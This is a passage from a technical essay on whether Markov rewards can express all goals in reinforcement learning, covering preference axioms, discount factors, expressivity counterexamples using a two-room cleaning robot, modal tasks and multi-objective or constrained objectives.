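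Some of the questions concern impossible events. In the two-room flat, a floor stays clean after vacuuming, so the robot can never vacuum the same dirty floor twice in a row. The owner still needs an opinion about that event, because Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to any environment.

### Why the discount has to vary

Designers usually choose one discount factor, γ, for the whole task. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows that this excludes some preferences that seem reasonable. In its example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table gives the utility of seven walks and the values produced by fitting Markov rewards with γ fixed at 0.9.

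| Walk | Utility | Value with γ fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Start on middle, jump to low | 80 | 80 |
| One step along middle, then jump to low | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, jump to middle, jump to low | 70 | 70 |
| One step along high, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |

The two walks that begin with one step along a path determine the reward for that step. This reward must be 60 − 70γ on the high path and 70 − 80γ on the middle path. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. A fixed discount therefore ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high path, although the utilities rank the high path above the middle. The values match the utilities if γ is 0.5 for a step along the high path and 0.875 for a step along the middle path.

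Pitis derived this more flexible form from the vNM axioms and three further ones. The most important is dynamic consistency, meaning that an agent ranks plans the same way just before and just after taking an action. The discount in his version can exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. In one example, an agent tries to stay on the high path but trips half the time and slides to the middle. A γ of 1.2 gives this plan a finite utility of 182.5, because the agent is sure to trip sooner or later. Earlier economists had ruled out discounts above 1 by imagining an agent that repeats one step forever and accumulates unlimited utility. Pitis answers that some repetitions cannot happen, and that it makes no sense to ask how a chess program values playing the same opening move repeatedly. Bowling and colleagues keep γ at or below 1.

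A designer who uses a fixed γ can still write a reward that ranks the best policy first. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the utility of the best policy and of every one-step departure from it. But that reward may rank longer departures in the wrong order, as in the cliff example, which matters if training never reaches the best policy.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result with a single extra axiom, *memorylessness*, under which what the owner wants to happen next does not depend on what has happened so far. Representing these preferences takes two numbers per step, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Their stronger axiom, *additivity*, fixes the multiplier at 1, so the rewards add up.

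Memorylessness and additivity differ when one activity changes how much you enjoy the next. Suppose a morning at the gym is worth 3 and a morning watching television is worth 2, but the gym leaves you so tired that you enjoy the afternoon half as much. If the afternoon is a concert worth 4, the gym day is worth 3 + 2 = 5 and the television day is worth 2 + 4 = 6, so the better morning leads to the worse day. This is consistent with memorylessness, because you would still choose the concert over a duller afternoon whatever you did in the morning, but it violates additivity, because the gym halves the concert's value.

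The most restrictive of their axioms, *path-obliviousness*, suits goals for which only the result counts. They say it fits chess and freestyle swimming but not figure skating. Under this axiom, the utility of a history is the value of its last state minus the value of its first.

| Condition added to the vNM axioms | Multiplier on what follows a step |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Any positive number, which may differ between steps |
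| Temporal γ-Indifference | Between 0 and 1, and may differ between steps |
| Temporal γ-Indifference with a single γ | The same for all steps |
| Additivity | Always 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | Always 1, and only the first and last states count |

Bowling and colleagues proved that their axiom covers both memorylessness (if γ may exceed 1) and additivity (if γ is always 1). The original memorylessness axiom excludes steps after which nothing matters, such as the end of a game, because they turn every preference about the future into indifference. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, amended the axiom to allow a multiplier of 0.

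The theorem complicates Sutton's phrase "a received scalar signal" because it provides two numbers for each step, a reward and a discount γ. If γ is constant, the designer can build it into the agent and send only the reward. If γ varies, either the agent has to know both numbers or the designer has to apply the discounts to the reward before sending it. Applying them beforehand keeps the signal to one number, but that number depends on the past. The designer has to remember only the running product of the discounts, not the whole history.

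### From histories to policies

The axioms concern lotteries over finite histories, but the owner wants to rank policies, which may run forever. Bowling and colleagues connect the two by assuming that she prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, she always prefers the histories it has produced so far. She can therefore prefer a robot that spends its first hour mapping the flat, even if it falls behind at the start.

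The assumption covers both goals with deadlines and goals that never end, but it can leave two policies unranked even if the owner has an opinion about every pair of histories. Suppose rewards are not discounted and one robot earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6. The lead changes at every step, so neither robot is preferred. The reward still expresses the goal, because the same pair is unranked under the goal.

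Abel and Ho (*The syntax and semantics of goals*, 2026) regard this as a natural way to compare policies but "just one choice". Pitis instead assumes that a policy's value is the limit of the values obtained by following it for more and more steps before switching to something else, so every endless policy gets a number of its own.

Bowling and colleagues' assumption also implies that policies that produce the same histories must rank equally. The ranking therefore ignores what the robot would have done in a room it can never enter, which most owners would accept. This rules out one of the known two-state counterexamples to Markov reward.

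Near misses are harder to judge. Suppose the robot drives along the top of a staircase and happens not to fall. Its history contains no accident, and Pitis objects that anyone evaluating it has to decide whether to judge what happened or what could have happened. He therefore takes preferences to be about *prospects*, each consisting of a starting state and a policy, before any uncertainty is resolved. Lotteries over histories also address much of this objection, since a policy of driving near the stairs gives some probability to histories in which the robot falls. Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way for people to express preferences about prospects.

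### Are the axioms fair demands on a goal?

Completeness has attracted the most criticism. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues take up Ruth Chang's objection that some things may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Chang remarks that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, because it "must be greater in some respect, such as mass or length".

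Having no preference in this sense is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a pound a week, but someone who can't compare life as a musician with life as a nurse will probably still be unable to choose if one of them pays an extra pound.

Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as an ideal. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of the vNM theory without it. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which was false as stated but holds under stronger assumptions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms. The owner likes A at least as much as B when every function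 in the set gives A at least as high an average as B. If some functions give A the higher average and others give B the higher average, she has no preference between the two.

A defender of reward can use this result by picking one function from the set and turning it into rewards. The reward will never reverse the owner's ranking of two options, but it will also rank pairs that she left open. It therefore fails Bowling and colleagues' test, which requires the two rankings to match exactly. This is no loss to an owner who doesn't mind how the robot settles the open cases, but one who left them open because they involve a hard moral choice has reason to object, since the designer has made that choice for her.

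Chang's example suggests a better defence for measurable goals. A stick and a billiard ball become comparable once we specify a respect, such as length, and a measurement supplies such a respect. Incomparability is therefore a more serious problem for Sutton's claim about all goals than for the narrower claim about measurable ones. But it remains a problem if the owner has two measurable goals and no rate of exchange between them.

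Critics also object to independence, mainly because it excludes some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues support it with a weaker principle that they find much harder to reject. Under this principle, the best way to continue after some history should be the same whether that history is still one possibility among many or has actually happened. Independence implies this principle, and so does common sense in most cases. If the robot plans to clean the kitchen if it finds the hall clean, then actually finding the hall clean is no reason to change the plan. Goals with a limit on average cost or risk can violate even the weaker principle. Continuity excludes goals that give safety absolute priority over everything else.

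Another objection is that people are not rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Philip Johnson-Laird documented many ways in which human behaviour departs from the vNM model. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. For example, a dieter who eats cake still has the goal of losing weight.

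That reply is convincing for lapses like the dieter's, but some inconsistencies are in the preferences themselves. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. Neither choice is a failed attempt to make the other. Anyone writing a reward for this person has to decide which preference is the real goal, and the axioms do not determine which.

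This problem matters in practice because developers train language models on people's comparisons between outputs. According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, existing guarantees for such methods assume that some reward underlies the comparisons, which is unrealistic and hard to verify. They also prove that a task can have a best policy even if no reward expresses the preferences, so a goal that breaks an axiom can still be clear enough to pursue. This can happen, for instance, when the task's owner treats certain events as an unacceptable risk.

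### Is the reward hypothesis a dogma?

Abel and colleagues call the reward hypothesis one of three dogmas of reinforcement learning. The other two are the field's habit of studying environments more closely than agents and its view of learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution. But they immediately add that the reward hypothesis does not deserve to be called a dogma, and that their title is a homage to W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". They compare the hypothesis to the Church–Turing thesis, which frames the study of computation in a similar way.

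They advise dropping the other two dogmas altogether but treating this one with more care. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, and should ask whether those axioms suit it. Since Abel also helped prove the theorem, the paper is best read as a warning about how to use the result rather than a challenge to the mathematics.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that living things violate two of the axioms, though they say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms. They object to completeness on the grounds that evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. This objection is weak because the axiom concerns the preferences of a single goal-holder. Nobody has to choose between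 grass and grasshoppers, and evolution has no preferences that could be incomplete.

Hamidi and Deacon's case against independence is stronger because it concerns a single animal. Body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so an animal's drives work more like conditions to satisfy than quantities to maximise. They give the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a budget, a kind of goal that Bowling and colleagues had already found to conflict with independence. Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many drives is not a problem in itself, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number.

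Abel and Ho have since moved the discussion from whether reward is adequate to what a reward means. They borrow the distinction in linguistics between syntax (form) and semantics (meaning). In their account, rewards are the syntax of a goal, and the preferences they stand for are its semantics. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, because doubling every reward would leave those preferences unchanged.

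In 2024, Abel and his co-authors described preferences as just another language for goals. Abel and Ho now speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as preferences of some kind. If so, alternatives to Markov reward differ in which preferences they can express and in how easy they are to compute with. Markov reward is easy to compute with because it allows dynamic programming, which finds good policies efficiently by calculating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

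## Which tasks can a reward based on the current state not express?

Designers nearly always use Markov rewards, yet some tasks that can be described in one sentence cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Abel and colleagues gave the standard examples in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who only tries to collect reward, so Alice has to translate the task into rewards. Defining what a task is and choosing a signal to convey it to Bob are separate problems. Reward is one possible signal, and how well it works depends on what Alice counts as a task.

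### What counts as a task

Designers often define a task as reaching a place or following one best policy. Abel and colleagues think this leaves out too much. In a textbook example, an agent moves around a small grid with a flag in one cell and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the flag as fast as possible, it doesn't rank an agent that walks into the fire below one that never leaves the start. Designers presumably care about that difference, so Abel and colleagues let them describe a task in any of three richer ways.

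She can name a *set of acceptable policies*. On the strict reading, a reward expresses this task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest return and every other policy earns less. On a weaker reading, the acceptable policies may earn different returns, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. She can also give an *ordering of policies*, which might rank some as excellent, some as good and some as ones to avoid, and leave some pairs unranked. Or she can give an *ordering of trajectories*, where a trajectory is a run of states and actions of fixed length. For example, she might want the agent to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

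In all three cases, Alice knows the environment, which has finitely many states. The policies are deterministic, and the return is counted from the starting state. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

### A different tool in each room

Suppose Bob, the cleaning robot, now has a broom and a mop. At every step it sweeps or mops the room it is in and then crosses to the other room. Alice wants it to use a different tool in each room, and she doesn't mind which goes where. This is a household version of Abel and colleagues' main counterexample, which has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state.

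The robot gets reward a for sweeping the hall and b for mopping it, and c for sweeping the kitchen and d for mopping it. It starts in the hall, and γ is 0.9. It is in the hall at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the discounted weights of these visits add up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The weights of the kitchen visits add up to about 4.74.

| In the hall | In the kitchen | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
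| Sweep | Mop | Yes | 5.26a + 4.74d |
| Mop | Sweep | Yes | 5.26b + 4.74c |
| Sweep | Sweep | No | 5.26a + 4.74c |
| Mop | Mop | No | 5.26b + 4.74d |

The two acceptable returns add up to 5.26(a + b) + 4.74(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible return, V, then the two unacceptable policies also earn 2V in total. Neither can earn more than V, so each earns exactly V. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

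The task still can't be expressed under the weaker reading, which requires each acceptable policy to earn more than each unacceptable one. The acceptable pair would then have the larger total, but the two totals are equal. The same argument, with the sum cut off after two steps, shows that no reward can express the corresponding ordering of trajectories.

These sums assume that the robot changes rooms at every step, but Abel and colleagues point out that changing the pattern of movement or the discount factor would not help. This follows from the *policy improvement theorem*, a standard result in reinforcement learning. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state produces a policy that is at least as good from every starting point. Suppose that some reward ranks both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, and that sweeping the hall and mopping the kitchen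 is optimal. If the other acceptable policy, mopping the hall and sweeping the kitchen, is not optimal, changing its tool in one of the rooms makes it no worse, but a change in either room produces an unacceptable policy. If it is optimal, both tools are optimal in both rooms, and all four policies tie. Either way, an unacceptable policy does at least as well as an acceptable one, which contradicts the assumption about the reward.

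A looser task can be easier to express. If Alice objects only to mopping both rooms, a reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for mopping gives the three acceptable policies returns of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 and the unacceptable one a return of 0, so it expresses the task on the weaker reading. No reward can express it on the strict reading, because the equal totals mean that if three of the four policies earn V, the fourth must too.

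On a grid where the state is the robot's position, a reward based on the current state can't express "always move in the same direction". Four policies satisfy this task, one for each direction. Skalse and Abate explain that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal, so if always going left and always going up are both optimal, then so is zigzagging between them, which breaks the rule. Abel and colleagues also give the example of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't contain that information.

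*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a general rule for when one reward and a pass mark can separate good policies from bad ones. We can write each policy as a list of weights, one for each combination of room and tool, and treat the list as a point in space. In the order a, b, c, d, sweeping the hall and mopping the kitchen is (5.26, 0, 0, 4.74). A reward and a pass mark that separate the policies exist exactly when no weighted average of the good points equals a weighted average of the bad points. Here the two good policies and the two bad ones have the same midpoint, (2.63, 2.63, 2.37, 2.37), so no reward and pass mark can separate them.

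Miura solves this by using two rewards and setting a minimum return for each. Mopping earns 1 in the first reward and −1 in the second, sweeping earns 0 in both, and the minimum returns are 2 and −8. The acceptable policies earn about 5 and −5, so they meet both minimums. A robot that never mops misses the minimum of 2, and a robot that always mops earns −10 in the second reward and misses the minimum of −8.

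### A room the robot never enters

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample also has two states, but a reward fails to express the task for a different reason. Suppose the robot can now stay in its room or cross to the other, and Alice accepts only one policy, staying in the hall but crossing back if the robot is ever in the kitchen. Another robot also stays in the hall, but it would remain in the kitchen if it were there. Both robots start in the hall and never leave, so they have identical histories and returns. No reward can rank one above the other, even if it depends on the whole history.

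This hardly matters for measurable goals, because nobody who watched the two robots could tell them apart. Miura calls such cases degenerate and sets them aside, and Bowling and colleagues exclude them by assuming that policies with the same histories rank equally. The problem also disappears if the robot starts in the kitchen even one day in a hundred, because a reward of 1 for each step in the hall then makes Alice's policy the only optimal one.

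### Finding a reward or proving that there is none

For all three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or correctly reports that none exists. A policy's return is a sum of unknown rewards, each multiplied by a known weight, so requiring one policy to have a higher return than another gives a linear inequality. Computers can efficiently find the best numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which is called *linear programming*.

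For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm also uses the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. It searches for rewards that make the acceptable policies tie and each fringe policy earn at least ε less, with ε as large as possible. If the largest possible ε is above 0, the resulting rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward can express it. With the broom and the mop, the fringe is the two unacceptable policies, and ε can't be above 0 because of the equal totals.

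Checking only the fringe saves a lot of work. With ten states and four actions there are over a million policies, but each has only thirty neighbours that differ in one state. The fringe is enough because of the policy improvement theorem. From any unacceptable policy, a series of one-state improvements leads to an optimal policy. If every fringe policy earns less than the acceptable ones, that optimal policy must be acceptable, so the series must pass through the fringe. Returns never fall along the way, so the original policy earns no more than some fringe policy, and therefore less than every acceptable one.

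The algorithm is of limited use to a designer. Alice has to know how every action changes the state, and she has to list the acceptable policies before she can get a reward for them. If her task is an ordering of policies, she may have to list every policy. Like the policy-matching reward, the algorithm requires her to know already what the robot should do.

The algorithm also requires that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if Alice can give only rewards of 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, at least for orderings of policies. An efficient method for this problem would yield efficient methods for a huge family of other problems, and no such method is known.

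The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or z". In the matching environment, the agent makes one choice, and chance then takes it to an end state with a reward of 0 or 1. Each variable has two end states, one for true and one for false. One action leads to either of them with equal probability. Alice ranks this action strictly between one that always earns 0 and one that always earns 1, so exactly one of the two end states must have a reward of 1. For each clause, another action leads by chance to one of the three end states that would satisfy it. Alice ranks this action above the one that always earns 0, so at least one of the three must have a reward of 1. Any reward that fits her ordering therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

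### How often do tasks fail?

Counterexamples with two states might be unusual cases, so Abel and colleagues also ran their algorithm on random tasks. Each data point covers 200 random sets of acceptable policies. Usually each set had two policies, and the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor (γ) of 0.95. They varied six things, including the number of states, γ and how unpredictable the effects of actions were.

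In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward. More tasks were expressible on the weaker reading than on the strict one. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies rose, and fell most strikingly as those policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues controlled how alike the policies were by starting from one policy and replacing its action in each state with a random one, with a chosen probability. They caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

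Similarity matters so much because, by the policy improvement argument, no reward works on either reading if the only two acceptable policies differ in more than one state. Changing one into the other a state at a time means passing through an unacceptable policy. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and only 8 of the other 80 differ from a given policy in exactly one state, so no Markov reward exists for nine out of ten pairs picked uniformly at random. The experiment therefore measures how demanding the requirement is, but not how often designers run into it, because people don't choose their goals by picking policies at random.

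Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that their algorithm had designed. They used the grid with the flag and the fire, where each move had a 35% chance of slipping to one side of the intended direction. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent would choose a safe sideways move and rely on a slip to carry it forward. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. It trained for 250 rounds of ten steps, and the experiment was repeated 50 times.

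With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, the policy it learned was slightly different from both. Abel and colleagues do not take this to show that the designed reward is better, because the usual reward encourages different behaviour and the designed one was built using a great deal of knowledge about the answer. When the designer knows everything about a grid this small, a suitable reward can exist, reach the agent and produce the intended behaviour.

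### Is the reward or the state at fault?

Bowling and colleagues trace the broom-and-mop problem to their fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. If the robot has swept the hall, Alice would rather it mopped the kitchen. If it has mopped the hall, she would rather it swept the kitchen. The axiom allows an earlier step to weaken a preference between two continuations but not to reverse it.

Miura suggests that tasks like this violate the independence axiom instead. Which diagnosis is right depends on what Alice compares. Suppose she tosses one coin to choose between the two acceptable policies and another to choose between the two unacceptable ones. Both tosses give each combination of room and tool the same average weight. If she compares only those weights, the tosses are identical, yet independence requires her to prefer the first. If she compares whole histories, the tosses differ, because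 the first always leads to a history she accepts and the second never does. Her preferences then satisfy independence and violate only the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues' diagnosis is more helpful because it shows that a memory of the last step is missing.

Alice can add that memory to the state, so that it records both the room and the last tool used. A reward of 1 for switching tools, and 0 otherwise, is then Markov. Both acceptable policies earn 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a return of 9, while the unacceptable ones earn 0. No other policy can earn 9, because a robot that changes both room and tool at every step always uses the same tool in the same room. For "always move in the same direction", the state would need to include the direction of the last move.

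Bowling and colleagues say that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the counterexample by constructing a new state in this way. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that enlarges the state automatically when rewards depend on the past. Reward machines, finite-state devices that record progress on a task, do this systematically.

Whether this rescues Markov reward or changes the question depends on what a state must let us predict. The room alone is enough to predict where the robot will go next, but not whether Alice will be pleased. If a state must also let us predict her reaction, the room was never a complete state, and the counterexample only shows that the description left something out. Abel, Dabney and colleagues take a similar view in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, and suggest using their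 algorithms to detect when a description of the state is inadequate for a task.

The original question is still fair, because engineers often inherit the state from whoever built the robot or simulator and need to know whether a reward based on that state can express their task. The problem may also be common when people give rewards by hand. Abel and colleagues cite work by James MacGlashan and others, who found that such rewards tend to depend on the agent's whole policy, not just its current state.

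Memory also increases the number of states. Recording the last tool, or that there hasn't been one yet, turns two states into six. Recording the last ten tools would multiply the number of states by about a thousand, and the robot would have to learn what to do in each. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason to focus on Markov rewards.

### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know which flat the robot will work in. If she has a list of possible flats with the same states and actions, she can combine their inequalities and look for one reward that satisfies them all. But Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment without having a single reward that works in all of them.

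In their example, an agent starts at random in a left or right room and chooses between two buttons at every step. In one environment, button 1 keeps it where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In the other environment, the buttons have the opposite effects. The task is to press 1 in the left room and 2 in the right room. In the first environment, this takes the agent to the left room and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for the left room and −1 for the right room expresses the task. In the second, the same presses take it to the right room and keep it there, so the rewards must be swapped, and no reward that depends only on the room works in both environments.

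A reward for the button presses would work in both, but the proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Abel and colleagues suspected that there were similar cases for rewards that also depend on actions, and the broom and mop example is one if the task is an ordering of policies. Suppose Alice ranks sweeping both rooms first, sweeping exactly one room second, and mopping both last. The two policies that sweep one room must then tie. If the robot changes rooms at every step, the weights are 5.26 for the hall and 4.74 for the kitchen, so the extra reward for sweeping instead of mopping must be 0.9 times as large in the hall as in the kitchen. But if a sticky door keeps the robot in the kitchen half the time, the weights become 3.79 and 6.21, and the extra reward must be 1.64 times as large in the hall. A reward can satisfy both conditions only if it gives nothing extra for sweeping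 in either room, but then all four policies tie.

Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice needs to know which environment Bob will inhabit. I think this applies mainly to tasks she states as policies. The same button presses mean "go left" in one environment and "go right" in the other, so I doubt they are a single goal. If she wants the agent to spend its time in the left room, one reward works in both environments. Bowling and colleagues' preferences over histories are goals of this kind.

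### Keeping the way back open

Some instructions seem to express a single goal but need different rewards in different environments. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to the start state. They call such tasks *modal* because the tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it actually does.

Skalse and Abate represent a modal task by a reward function R(s, a, τ), where s is the state, a is the action and τ gives the probability of each next state. For instance, an agent might receive 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot return to the start. In a known environment τ is fixed, so an ordinary Markov reward is enough.

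One reward can't work everywhere. Suppose two flats differ only in the kitchen door, which swings freely in one and locks behind the robot in the other. One robot goes into the kitchen and cleans there forever, while another stays in the hall. Alice prefers the kitchen robot if the door swings freely and the hall robot if it locks. But each robot has the same history in both flats, so any reward that depends only on histories gives it the same return in both, and must rank the robots wrongly in at least one.

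Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works everywhere for a modal task unless the task is *vacuous*. A task is vacuous if some ordinary reward gives the same ranking whatever τ is, so the result follows immediately from the definition, as they acknowledge. Examples such as the door are more informative, because they show that a sensible instruction can fail to be vacuous.

Modal tasks are a more serious problem than the broom and the mop because remembering the past does not solve them. Whether they count as measurable depends on who is judging. The robot's history doesn't reveal whether the door locks, but Alice may know because she has read the label on the lock. If she adds the type of door to the state, one ordinary reward works in both flats. But to do this for every possible environment, the state would have to include everything that affects what the agent can do.

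Designers may want modal instructions because they are more robust. If a robot trains in a simulation that underestimates how easily it slips, telling it to avoid places from which it could quickly get into danger leaves some margin for that error, whereas telling it only to avoid danger does not. Skalse and Abate add that work on preventing agents from causing side effects is natural to describe in modal terms.

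They sketch a way for an agent to learn modal tasks without knowing τ in advance. Alongside its main task, the agent estimates how well it could do at another task, such as returning to the start, and uses the estimate to adjust its reward. For example, it might multiply its cleaning reward by a number that falls to 0 when it cannot return. To avoid danger, it could estimate the value of reaching an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and subtract that from its reward. If only the first arrival counts, the penalty would be 1 when the unsafe state is one step away and about 0.24 when it is five steps away.

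The agent would still maximise a single number, but it would calculate that number partly from its own estimates of what the environment allows. Skalse and Abate left building and testing the method to later work. They expect it to learn the best policy in simple environments, but worry that the agent might not explore enough to make good estimates. A robot that learns only by trial and error would also have to go into the kitchen to find out that the locking door stops it from getting back.

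## Can one number carry several objectives or an aversion to risk?

The owner of a cleaning robot may want quiet as well as clean floors, and she may prefer a robot that does a decent job every evening to one that is brilliant on some evenings and useless on others. An ordinary reward has to express all of these preferences as one number per step. Skalse and Abate work out when a Markov reward can express preferences like these.

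### A fixed rate of exchange

They start with several reward functions for one environment and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns under each. In their Theorem 1, a single Markov reward reproduces the ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a)

The weights w are fixed, so a single reward works if the owner will always give up two points of quiet for one point of cleaning, but not if her rate of exchange depends on how much of each she already has.

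The proof uses the fact that all of a policy's returns are linear functions of the same weights, one for each combination of state and action. The owner's rule depends only on the k original returns, so the new return can depend only on them too. A linear function that depends only on k other linear functions must be a weighted sum of them.

The table shows what this excludes, using invented scores for cleaning and quiet.

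| Policy | Average cleaning | Average quiet | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum all evening | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the dock | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each evening between these | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sweep slowly | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the owner ranks policies by the lower of the two averages, so that neither objective does too badly. She ranks the coin toss above both of the policies it mixes. Under any single reward, the return from the coin toss is halfway between the returns from vacuuming and staying on the dock, so it can't be higher than both. This is true even if the reward depends on the whole history.

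Thresholds fail in the same way. If she counts how many of the two averages reach 5, the coin toss scores two, and each of the options it chooses between scores one.

Priority orderings fail for another reason. Suppose the owner puts quiet first and uses cleaning only to break ties. The reward must give cleaning some weight, or it could not break ties. But if a point of cleaning counts for even a thousandth of a point of quiet, ten points of cleaning outweigh a loss of 0.005 points of quiet, a trade the owner would reject. No weight is small enough, because a policy that randomises can make the loss of quiet arbitrarily small.

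Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward expresses any of these rules, except in trivial cases, such as when one objective always has the lower average. They require the reward to rank every policy correctly. If the owner only needs the best policy to rank first, a reward with a large enough weight on quiet can express a priority ordering, provided the environment has finitely many states and actions. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the nonzero differences in quiet between them can't be arbitrarily small.

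The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. Suppose the group and each of its members have utility functions, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member's average utility is the same under both. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and compared all lotteries over them, whereas an environment can have infinitely many histories, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those histories. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's result does not hold in general under these looser conditions, so their theorem needed its own proof.

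### Averages and single evenings

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) raise a related problem with weighted sums in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Some good compromises never score highest, whatever the weights. For example, if cleaning has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, slow sweeping scores 4, while the better of vacuuming and staying on the dock always scores at least 5.

If the owner cares about average noise and dirt, she loses nothing, because the coin toss beats slow sweeping on both. But if she cares about each evening, the coin toss is useless to her, since every evening is either noisy or dirty.

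In that case she can score each evening by the lower of its two totals and average those scores. Slow sweeping gets 4 and everything else, including the coin toss, gets 0. The score is a utility function over histories, so she can encode it by giving the robot each change in the score as its reward, although whoever computes the reward has to keep both running totals. A single reward can therefore represent the average of each evening's lower total, but not the lower of the two average totals, which is the rule that Skalse and Abate studied.

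### A limit on an average

Engineers often state a goal as one quantity to maximise and a limit on another. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within set limits.

In their worked example, the agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time. The goal is to maximise the average of r₁ while keeping the average of r₂ at 0 or above.

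| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let lottery A give RL or RR with equal probability, and let lottery B always give LL. We then mix each lottery with RR at equal odds.

| Lottery | Average r₁ | Average r₂ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
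| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Before the mixing, A is better than B because B breaks the limit. After it, the lottery containing B is better because RR raises its average r₂ to the limit. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function or reward represents this goal.

The goal violates continuity too. Bowling and colleagues' example of this mistakenly treats RR as breaking the limit, but LR can replace it. An even chance of LR or RR averages 0 on both rewards, so it ranks below A and above LR. Mixing A with any share of LR, however small, breaks the limit and is therefore worse than the even chance. A alone is better than the even chance, so no mixture of A and LR exactly matches the even chance in value.

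Limits on averages can also mean that the best policy has to randomise. RR is the only single history within the limit, and it earns nothing on r₁, while tossing a coin between LL and RR earns 0.5 on average. With a single reward, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise.

Miura shows that a set of rewards, each with a minimum return, can separate any group of deterministic policies a designer finds acceptable from the unacceptable ones, provided that policies that behave identically are always in the same group. The number of rewards needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies. This works because each deterministic policy is a corner of the space of possible policies, so a single straight cut can remove it and leave the other corners in place.

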